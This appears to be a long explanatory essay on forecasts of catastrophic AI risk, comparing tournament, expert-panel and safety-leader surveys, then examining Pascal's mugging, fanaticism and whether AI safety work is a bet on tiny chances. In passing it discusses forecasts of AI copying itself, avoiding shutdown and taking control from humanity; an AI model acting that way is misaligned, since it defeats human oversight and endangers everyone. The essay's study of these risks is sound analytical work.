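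Their disagreement was not mainly about the next few years either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by only 1.2 points. This crux mattered to the sceptics because they put little trust in theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would shift their views.

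The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond humans in every relevant way, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer, with the concerned giving a 40 per cent chance and the sceptics a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

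Much of the disagreement is therefore about time. The sceptics think people will have centuries to adapt after AI overtakes them at most kinds of thinking, while the concerned think people may have only years. The thousand-year figures deserve little weight as forecasts, and they cover outcomes much milder than extinction. But they show that most of the sceptics did not dismiss the danger. Many also found even their own low estimates for this century worrying.

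Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the second species argument, pointing out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of large mammals. The concerned were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps. One commenter on the results objected that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record always supports expecting no break. Both points seem right, which may be why eight weeks of discussion didn't settle the disagreement.

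### What do experts expect in 2026?

Since June 2025 the institute has run monthly surveys of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters. In the ninth wave, from May to June 2026, it asked about catastrophes caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The 2022 tournament used nearly the same definition, so it is possible to set the medians side by side:

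| Chance of such a catastrophe by | 2022 superforecasters | 2022 AI experts | 2026 experts, if progress is slow | 2026 experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 2% | 10% |

"Slow" and "rapid" refer to AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. For 2050 and 2100, the median expert's risk estimate in 2026 differs between the two scenarios by about as much as superforecasters' and experts' estimates differed in 2022. The 2022 and 2026 groups were different people, so the match may be a coincidence, but the risk estimates depend heavily on the assumed speed of progress.

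In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least one event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

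*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the experts' median forecasts were 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050 when the speed of progress was not specified. Both figures are closer to those in the slow column than to those in the rapid one. In the panel's original description of slow progress, genuine scientific breakthroughs still came almost entirely from laboratories run by people. That is already out of date in mathematics, although household robots are nowhere near what the rapid scenario describes. If progress is faster than the experts assumed, their reasoning implies a higher risk.

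These experts also see possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the next wave, the forecasts for rapid progress included a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

The eighth wave, from April to May, covered the timing of AGI, defined as an affordable system that could outperform nine out of ten professionals at almost all the tasks in every mainly non-physical job. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. A person who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent, so it would be misleading to shorten the result to "experts expect AGI by 2050", as news stories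 might.

Experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters had changed their forecasts more. Even so, AI nearly reached one of the year-end forecasts while the survey was still open. METR measures the length of software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that METR measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours on 8 May.

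### A test case from mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving another, or substantially helping to solve it, by 2027, a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and a 60 per cent chance by 2040.

Those who gave high figures often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. One doubter quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of them. Several thought AI would first need an entirely new design.

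On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). Scientific American pointed out that the proof solved the problem as written, but relied on an outside force that many experts had not pictured as part of it. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no such force, the mathematician Terence Tao reported. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was proved with AI the same month.

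In substance, the experts gave a 20 per cent chance by 2030 to something that happened within about a year. The miss is smaller on the question's formal terms, which required recognition by the Clay Institute. The institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed this and gave 2 per cent for 2027 but 40 per cent for 2030, as he explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The panel's 20 per cent therefore mixes doubts about AI with doubts about the prize rules. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", and forecasters who thought AI incapable of such work will score well on it.

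### Why do surveys give such different answers?

In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave much higher figures than the panel. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 per cent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

People who think the danger is negligible seldom spend their careers on it, so they rarely become leaders in AI safety. Suppose half the people who study the question put the risk at 1 per cent and half put it at 25 per cent, and only the second group goes to work in the field. A survey of the field will find a median estimate of 25 per cent, whichever group is right. Selection can affect superforecasters too, because they earned the title on short-range questions, where forecasts of little change are often right.

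The safety leaders were also answering a different question from the tournament experts. One put extinction alone below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The safety leaders' 25 per cent and the tournament experts' 3 per cent could both be right, because an AI could take control and leave most people alive.

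Definitions of "catastrophic" vary even more. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. A million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough to qualify, according to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same study. LEAP's much lower forecast, 0.3 per cent by 2030, counts only catastrophes that cause more than 800 million deaths.

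Surveys of AI researchers have the same trouble with dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061, in a paper published in 2018, to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The 2047 date was for machines outdoing humans at every task. When the organisers asked about automating every occupation, the median was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

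Forecasts can depend heavily on the format of the answer. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When they asked for it as "1 in X", with examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Experts and superforecasters have more settled views and more practice with probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

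Researchers can also misread the answers. The panel's first working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally said that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. The organisers had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the closest of three descriptions. That percentage can be very different from the chance of rapid progress, just as a pollster who expects a candidate to win 23 per cent of the vote thinks the candidate has almost no chance of winning. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected the wording. The Wave 9 figures don't depend on that answer, since the organisers only asked forecasters to suppose that progress is slow or rapid.

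### Which meanings of "remote" survive?

The forecasts no longer support the view that AI more capable than people is a remote prospect, if "remote" means improbable or centuries away. Even the sceptics in the 2023 exercise gave such AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, at least for mental work. When recent forecasts of AI's abilities have been wrong, progress has nearly always come sooner than expected.

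People have also forecast badly when they judged an outcome unlikely because they found it hard to imagine. Many doubted that AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem, for example, because they couldn't see how a system like today's would have the necessary ideas, but what they could picture turned out to be a poor guide to what AI could do.

By the panel's figures, an AI catastrophe in the next few years is still improbable, and the fact that forecasters have underestimated AI progress doesn't refute that. For the rest of the century, median forecasts range from well under 1 per cent to 25 per cent, depending on the group and the event, and no accuracy test has shown which group to believe. Someone can expect rapid AI progress and still think extinction unlikely. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who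 replied raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 per cent to 6 per cent.

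## Should a tiny chance of an enormous loss decide what to do?

A town that goes by expected value would repair the dam to remove a one in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, which amounts to 10 expected deaths. A one in a trillion chance of 10 trillion deaths, counting people not yet born, also amounts to 10 expected deaths. By this rule, the town should pay just as much to remove that danger, although the money will make no difference in all but one case in a trillion. Many people who would gladly repair the dam refuse to apply the rule to the second danger.

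A sacrifice that will probably turn out to be pointless can still be sensible. The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (not the Stuart Russell of the gorilla problem) gives an example in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). Kayla has a slight cough, probably from an allergy, but she skips her mother's birthday party because it might be COVID and her grandfather will be there. Russell asks how far this reasoning can go as the probability shrinks and the stakes grow. Philosophers and mathematicians have argued about this question for more than three centuries. Whether the risk from AI is a tiny chance of an enormous loss is a separate question.

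### Three bets that expected value recommends

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on the existence of God. If God exists, a believer gains eternal happiness, and if not, the believer has lost only some worldly pleasures. Even if the chance that God exists is one in a million, an infinite reward multiplied by that chance is still infinite, so the bet beats any finite pleasure. The same is true of any probability above zero. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might reward doubters. Both choices then have infinite expected value, so the calculation favours neither.

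The St Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle, needs no infinite prize. You toss a fair coin until it lands tails. If that happens on toss *n*, you win 2<sup>*n*</sup> dollars, so you have a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. The expected winnings are

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without limit. Someone who maximises expected money should pay any price to play, although the chance of winning $1,024 or more is only one in 512. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person, which helps explain why nobody would pay a fortune for a ticket. But the puzzle returns if the prizes are something that keeps its value however much of it there is, as many people think lives saved do.

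In Pascal's mugging, the outcome depends on a stranger's word instead of a coin. In the version the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007, a stranger threatens to kill an unimaginable number of people by magic unless you hand over five dollars. In Bostrom's 2009 version, which Hiller and Hasan (2023) retell in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, the mugger has no weapon and makes only promises. He asks Pascal for the 10 livres in his wallet and offers to bring back double tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money, which is worth 20 livres in expectation. When Pascal still refuses, the mugger says that he has magical powers and can deliver any finite reward. If Pascal thinks there is even one chance in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>) that the mugger will keep his promise, whatever it is, the mugger can promise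 10<sup>18</sup> days of bliss, which gives Pascal 100 expected days for his 10 livres.

Pascal's natural defence is that bigger promises are less believable. But to keep the expected value from rising, his probability has to fall at least as fast as the promise grows, and the mugger can enlarge a promise very easily. The number 10<sup>10</sup> has 11 digits. Raising 10 to that power gives a number with ten billion and one digits, and the mugger only has to add one more 10 to the expression. Pascal would then have to become more certain that the mugger is lying than he is of anything else he believes.

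He could fix a formula in advance. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal puts the chance of receiving *x* promised days of bliss at

1 / (1,000,000 × (*x* + 1,000)).

This probability is about one in a billion for a single day, and it falls so fast for longer promises that none is worth even a millionth of a day in expectation. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that for any promise of *x* days, 2<sup>*x*</sup> colleagues are silently promising the same. For 100 days, that makes about 10<sup>30</sup> colleagues, each with roughly one chance in 1.1 billion of delivering, for a total of about 10<sup>23</sup> expected days. Even if Pascal gives the story only one chance in 10<sup>18</sup> of being true, the offer is still worth more than 100,000 expected days. He could avoid this result by switching to a formula that falls exponentially, but his only reason for choosing it would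 be that he wants to keep his wallet.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every rule for handling such cases runs into trouble, so replacing expected value with another rule does not avoid the problem. In their story, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9 per cent chance of giving you ten years. You accept, and he offers ten times as many years again if you let him cut the probability by another 0.1 per cent of its current value. You keep accepting such offers until you have made 50,000 trades.

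| Trades accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10<sup>693</sup> | about 50% |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

You die that night, as anyone could have predicted. Each trade looked excellent because it multiplied the prize by ten and added almost no risk, but together the trades exchanged a certain year of life for a prize you had almost no chance of winning.

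The argument works for any sure good and any tiny probability, not just those in the story. A theory is *timid* if it implies that, at some point in the chain, no prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in the chance of getting it. If there is no such point, the devil can always find a prize big enough to make the next trade an improvement. Each trade multiplies the probability by 0.999, so finitely many trades bring it below any positive number. The devil can therefore take you from the sure good to the tiny chance by improvements alone.

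If the last ticket is better than the first, the theory is *reckless*, meaning that however good a sure thing is, some tiny chance of a large enough prize beats it. Most philosophers now call this view fanaticism. If the last ticket is not better than the first, even though each ticket is better than the one before, the theory is *non-transitive*, meaning that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. So every theory is timid, reckless or non-transitive.

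Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity, though they think their paradox could reasonably make someone more open to it. The drawback is that a person who welcomes each of the devil's trades but prefers the first ticket to the last would pay a little for every trade, pay again to get the first ticket back, and be willing to do it all again.

The same argument works for losses, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness. A reckless person would accept a century of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently longer period. A timid person would sometimes refuse an enormous reduction in possible suffering because it made the remaining suffering very slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even harder to defend for losses than for gains.

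### Ways of refusing the mugger

Hiller and Hasan accept expected value reasoning but dispute the mugger's calculation. In their dialogue, a stranger asks Pascal how he knows that the people in the alley are all working together, since one of them might reward him for keeping his wallet. The mugger has drawn attention to one remote possibility, but there are many unmentioned ones, and if they are symmetrical, they cancel out. Ord and colleagues used much the same argument to dismiss the danger of dropping a pencil.

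This "many muggers" reply is attractive because it needs no new theory of rational choice, but it works only if the possibilities balance almost perfectly. If the mugger's word makes the probability of a reward for paying even 10<sup>-20</sup> higher than that of an equal reward for refusing, he can promise 10<sup>22</sup> days, and the difference is worth 100 days in expectation. The reply therefore requires that his word count for nothing as evidence, which is a strong claim, since people sometimes keep their promises. It also doesn't help with a remote danger when the evidence points clearly one way.

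Another remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this and calls it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. The simplest version fails because any outcome is improbable when described in enough detail. A 50 per cent chance of ten more happy years can be divided into millions of slightly different decades, each very unlikely, and a person who ignored them all would give the offer no value. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a revised version called tail discounting, which ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties.

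Even the repaired version makes too much depend on the threshold. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of saving a billion lives is no better than a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of saving one. The mugger also still wins if he can persuade Pascal that his chance is 1.1 in 100,000. And a government that considered its decisions one at a time could ignore 100,000 independent risks, each just under the threshold, and face a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

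A third approach sets an upper limit on value. Suppose *x* extra years of happy life are worth 100*x*/(*x* + 100) units. A hundred years are then worth 50 units, ten thousand about 99, and no number of years is worth 100. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10<sup>16</sup> that the mugger will keep his promise, no promise can be worth more than 10<sup>−14</sup> units to him, so he keeps his money.

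But ceilings also affect ordinary gambles. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. One gives 10<sup>10</sup> years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10<sup>80</sup> years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10<sup>10</sup> years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second outweighs all the extra years, even though heads is as likely as tails.

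If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, the importance of helping people today also depends on how well things have gone elsewhere. If there were enough happy civilisations in distant galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would be a trivial improvement. A ceiling can even favour remote prospects. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records show a long and happy past. A benefit to everyone alive would hardly count, because the world is already near the ceiling. It might be better to help only a few people, and only if a far-fetched conspiracy theory is right that the past was really terrible.

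A limit on how bad losses can be is even harder to believe, because it would mean that once enough people had suffered, the suffering of another billion would hardly make things worse.

Ordinary risk aversion isn't enough to make someone refuse the mugger's offer, because he can promise more to make up for it. Suppose someone values lives saved by their square root, so that saving four lives is only twice as good as saving one. Offered one life for certain or a one in a million chance of saving *N* lives, this person gambles once *N* exceeds a trillion, because √*N* then exceeds a million. Without risk aversion, the threshold would be a million. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets cautious people give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes, has the same limitation unless it also includes a ceiling.

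For losses, risk aversion gives people more reason to guard against remote possibilities. Cautious people pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, which is why they buy insurance. To disregard a tiny chance of an enormous loss, they would have to be extremely risk-seeking about the worst outcomes, which is the opposite of what most people mean by prudence.

Anyone who accepts a ceiling also has to allow for being wrong about it. On one popular view, people should treat uncertainty about values much like uncertainty about facts. Someone 99 per cent confident in a ceiling would then value a prize at roughly 0.99 times its value with the ceiling plus 0.01 times its value without one. That sum has no ceiling, so the mugger can still succeed with a promise about 100 times as large. Beckstead and Thomas note that this could equally be a reason to reject the popular view.

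### The case for accepting the gamble

A fanatic accepts every trade the devil offers and the conclusion that follows. One drawback is what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward beats any sure good, the same chance of an infinite reward must beat it too, which brings back Pascal's wager. They imagine distant descendants who are almost certain that nobody can achieve anything of infinite value. These people can spend their resources on a finite utopia or on research into infinite rewards. If they were infinity-obsessed, they would probably choose the research and continue it as long as they were not completely sure it was hopeless.

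The St Petersburg game causes another difficulty. Each of its prizes is finite, but if the prizes are suitably chosen, a fanatic values an unplayed game more than any of them. A fanatic who has just won any prize would therefore trade it for another game, even though the new game is no better than the first was before it was played.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should accept these drawbacks. His central example is a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other does speculative physics that has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the far future. Most people feel that saving the life is obviously better, but Wilkinson doubts that their feelings about small probabilities are very reliable. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with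 a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

That warning is fair, but it applies equally to the feeling that each of the devil's trades is good. Wilkinson's first argument, the continuum argument, is a version of that chain of trades. It starts with saving one life for certain, then moves to a 0.999999 probability of saving 10<sup>10</sup> lives. He concedes that someone who finds fanaticism less plausible than refusing a trade can refuse one.

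Wilkinson also answers Monton's argument that maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of bets, but that a person lives only once and won't make enough bets for the long shots to succeed. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people are choosing for themselves. But in moral decisions, he says, what matters is how the whole world goes, and that depends on the choices of countless people. Taken together, their long shots may well produce a good result.

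His Egyptology argument is named after an older objection to the view that the best world is the one with the highest average happiness. On that view, whether it is good to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd. Anyone who rejects fanaticism risks a similar absurdity. The clearest version of the argument uses a table of happy lives. The numbers here are invented. Nobody knows which column describes the real world, and nobody can now change what happened in Egypt.

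| Happy lives | 10% chance | 0.01% chance | 89.99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Egypt, whatever you do | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Added by plan A | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Added by plan B | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total with plan A | 1 trillion + 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with plan B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Plan A is obviously better if we count only what the plans add, because it gives a far larger chance of far more lives. But in total, including Egypt, plan B offers a 10.01 per cent chance of 1,000 lives, and plan A offers a 10 per cent chance of about a trillion. A timid theory implies that, for some numbers like these, no increase in the number of lives can outweigh the slightly higher probability. Such a theory ranks plan A above plan B when Egypt is left out but not when it is included. A theory can avoid this only by being reckless or giving up transitivity.

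This argument relies on the principle that adding the same unaffected background to two options never changes which is better. Jeffrey Russell found a flaw in that principle. Suppose a St Petersburg game, W, has a 1/2 chance of creating 2 happy lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Games X and Y use the result of W and one extra coin toss. X creates one life if the coin lands heads, and twice as many as W, minus one, if it lands tails. Y does the same with heads and tails swapped. X has a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on. That is one life fewer than W at every probability, so W is better than X, and by the same reasoning W is better than Y.

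If the background never matters, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there. But whichever way the extra coin lands, X and Y together create 1 + (2W − 1) = 2W lives, as many as the two copies of W, so the principle implies that something is better than itself.

Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, accepts that this makes the original argument unsound, but maintains that a more careful version is still compelling. Such a version could limit the principle to gambles with finitely many possible results. Russell's contradiction needs a game with infinitely many, while the table above has only three columns, and Russell himself grants that restricted versions of the principle can support fanaticism. But it is still unclear whether the restriction makes sense, because the reason for ignoring ancient Egypt was that nobody can affect it, which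 has nothing to do with how many results a gamble has.

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, leaves Egypt aside and argues for fanaticism only in rescues. A volcano threatens two islands, and you have the only boat. You can certainly reach the small island, where there is one person, but you have only a one in three chance of reaching the large island, where there are four. Suppose first that you know the names of all five people but not who is where. If you go to the small island, each person's chance of rescue is 1/5 = 3/15, the chance that they are there. If you head for the large island, it is 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15. Heading for the large island gives everyone a better chance, so it seems better. Finding out who is on which island shouldn't change that, since everyone's life matters equally.

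The reasoning works for any numbers. With *n* people on the small island, *m* on the large one and a probability *p* of reaching the large one, each person has a better chance if the large island is chosen whenever *pm* is greater than *n*. However small *p* is, this holds if *m* is large enough. Even people who ignore tiny probabilities in their own lives should see some force in this argument, because each islander is only choosing between a larger and a smaller chance of the same thing.

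But suppose there is one person on the small island, two million on the large one, and a one in a million chance of reaching the large one. Trying for the large island doubles everyone's chance of survival, from about one in two million to about one in a million. It also creates a 999,999 in a million chance that everybody dies, when you could have been sure of saving someone. A person who cares about having at least one survivor, as well as about each individual's chances, can reject Kowalczyk's first step. His argument also has problems when infinitely many people are involved, as Russell's objection suggests it would.

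### Can anyone avoid fanaticism completely?

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real long shots seldom involve a choice between a certainty and a tiny probability. A candidate might already have a 50 per cent chance of winning, for example, and one person's vote would raise that chance very slightly rather than save the candidate from certain defeat. Opponents of fanaticism presumably want to limit the importance of tiny differences in probability as well as tiny probabilities.

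Tarsney proves that nobody can do this in every case without giving up something very basic. Take the rule that saving one more life for certain always outweighs a one in 1,000 chance of any loss, however large. Imagine a wheel with 1,000 equally likely numbers, and a programme that will save 1,000 people whichever number comes up. The first change to the programme adds one person to those saved on every number, but subtracts 1,000 if the wheel stops at 1. The second change also adds one person on every number, but subtracts 1,000 at number 2, and so on through all the numbers. After 1,000 changes, every number has gained 1,000 people and lost 1,000, so the programme is the same as it was at the start, even though the rule counts every change as an improvement.

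A threshold of one in a trillion only makes the circle of preferences longer. To escape it, a person would have to deny that a guaranteed better outcome is always preferable to a guaranteed worse one, or hold that some outcomes are so good that nothing could improve them.

Ceilings and tail discounting avoid the circle, but only by letting some tiny differences count for a great deal. Tail discounting removes only the extreme ends of a gamble, so a change from 50 to 50.0001 per cent in the chance of a disaster still counts. Tarsney concludes that people who find fanaticism unacceptable should not demand its opposite. He favours a middle position that lets them leave some of these gambles unranked. This position is consistent, but it gives little guidance to someone who has to choose.

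### Where the paradoxes begin

No known theory avoids all of these problems. Jeffrey Russell, who doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, writes that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange." But the paradoxes depend on extremely small probabilities or on stakes that can grow without limit. The dam involves neither, so people who disagree about the mugger can still agree about the dam. A rule that ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 would still count the dam's one in 1,000 risk. A ceiling on value that matters only for astronomical numbers would hardly affect the value of 10,000 lives, and a risk-averse town would have even more reason to make the repair.

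Even if fanaticism is true, extremely small probabilities may be too uncertain to use. Kowalczyk imagines a reliable expert who tells you that a small donation has a one in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. That is 1.25 expected lives, slightly better than saving one person for certain. If the expert's figure could be off by just one in 100 quadrillion either way, the true expected number could be anywhere between 0.25 and 2.25. A fanatic could still use the middle of the range, but would have little reason to be confident that the donation was the better choice.

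## Is preparing for a second intelligent species a bet on a tiny chance?

The Economist's reviewer thought that a remote prospect could still deserve hard thinking because its consequences would be so large. In 2023 the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price gave this idea a slogan, *Big Bang, Low Bar*. The more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If we go by expected value, a failure that would do twice the harm has to be half as likely.

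Price was responding to an editorial in Nature, which had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. He argued that the editors had dismissed the danger without the certainty that such a dismissal needs, though he did not claim they were wrong about it. Emergency doctors test many people whose hearts turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse than wasting a test. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. Price thinks that with AI, the worse mistake is ignoring a real danger, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it.

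This is a good argument for studying a danger, but it doesn't show that the danger should be a top priority. Paying some researchers costs little, but making the risk a top priority takes money and attention from other problems. To justify that, we also need to know how much we could reduce the risk and what we would give up.

Price conflates these questions in his example. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100. For AI that could wipe out humanity, he suggests a stricter standard taken from commercial flying, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. But that standard is a limit on how much risk to accept, and the right limit depends on what people get in return. Airlines could prevent all accidents by never flying, but people would lose the benefits of air travel.

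### Is it Pascal's wager?

Richards and colleagues, in their Noema essay, compare the case for prioritising extinction by AI to Pascal's wager. They say the argument ends reasoned debate by giving an unlikely outcome an "infinite cost", which outweighs everything else. They argue that AI researchers who accepted this would want to stop all AI research, or even bomb data centres. Most don't, so Richards and colleagues conclude that at some level these researchers think extinction is very unlikely. They add that an asteroid could also wipe us out, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing that and concentrate on problems such as clean energy.

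The essay's conclusion is milder than the comparison suggests. It calls some research on unlikely extinction events worthwhile, and objects only to making AI extinction a global priority alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. Asteroids fit that position well, because astronomers search for dangerous ones but nobody treats the search as humanity's most urgent task.

The comparison with Pascal's wager fails for two reasons. First, the argument doesn't need an infinite loss, because the deaths of eight billion people would be a finite loss and large enough to matter. Second, the probabilities people give are not tiny. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, or about 30 million expected deaths at today's population, and that is one of the lower published estimates. Many people who work on AI safety say 10 per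 cent or more. They may be wrong, but 1 and 10 per cent are ordinary probabilities, and a surgeon might tell a patient that an operation has a 1 per cent chance of killing him.

Societies routinely guard against much smaller risks. Jet engines very rarely fail, and an airliner can fly on its remaining engine, but pilots still rehearse engine failures and brief for one before each take-off. A single briefing has less than a one in a million chance of preventing a fatal crash, yet most people would call a pilot who skipped it careless. This suggests that one in a million is not too small to matter, though it doesn't tell us what to do about a chance of one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

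### The chance of making a difference

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues that this reply uses the wrong probability. The one that matters is the probability that your action changes the outcome. Suppose everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send us all to heaven or all to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but the offer is still a mugging, because there is almost no chance that the stranger can do it. How easily you could prevent a catastrophe need not depend on how likely it is.

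Thornley thinks people's chances of affecting AI are high enough to pass this test. The outcome is still open, and almost anyone can reach a politician or the head of an AI company through a few acquaintances. That shows that people can have some influence, but not how much.

With eight billion people alive, an action that cuts the risk of everyone dying by one in a million saves 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives in expectation. How much an action cuts the risk depends on who takes it. The inputs in the following examples are invented.

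Suppose 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together lower the risk of extinction from 5 to 4 per cent. On average, each person lowers it by one in a million. One more person would probably add less, because others have already taken the most promising problems. If the newcomer adds a tenth as much, they would lower the risk by one in ten million.

A research programme costs $100 million and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a useful safety method. If it finds one, there is a 10 per cent chance that companies adopt the method and would not have found it themselves. In that case, the method lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. The programme's expected reduction in risk is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 100,000.

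A government can require safety tests for every powerful system. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent, and the tests would prevent one catastrophe in 20, requiring them has a one in 400 chance (0.05 × 0.05) of preventing one.

| Who acts | Cut in the risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| One more researcher | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| A research programme | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
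| A government | 1 in 400 | 20 million |

For the government, this is not a bet on a tiny chance. An individual researcher's chance of making the difference is tiny, but so is a voter's chance of deciding a national election. If all 10,000 researchers declined to do the work because a one in a million chance seemed too small to matter, they would together give up 80 million expected lives.

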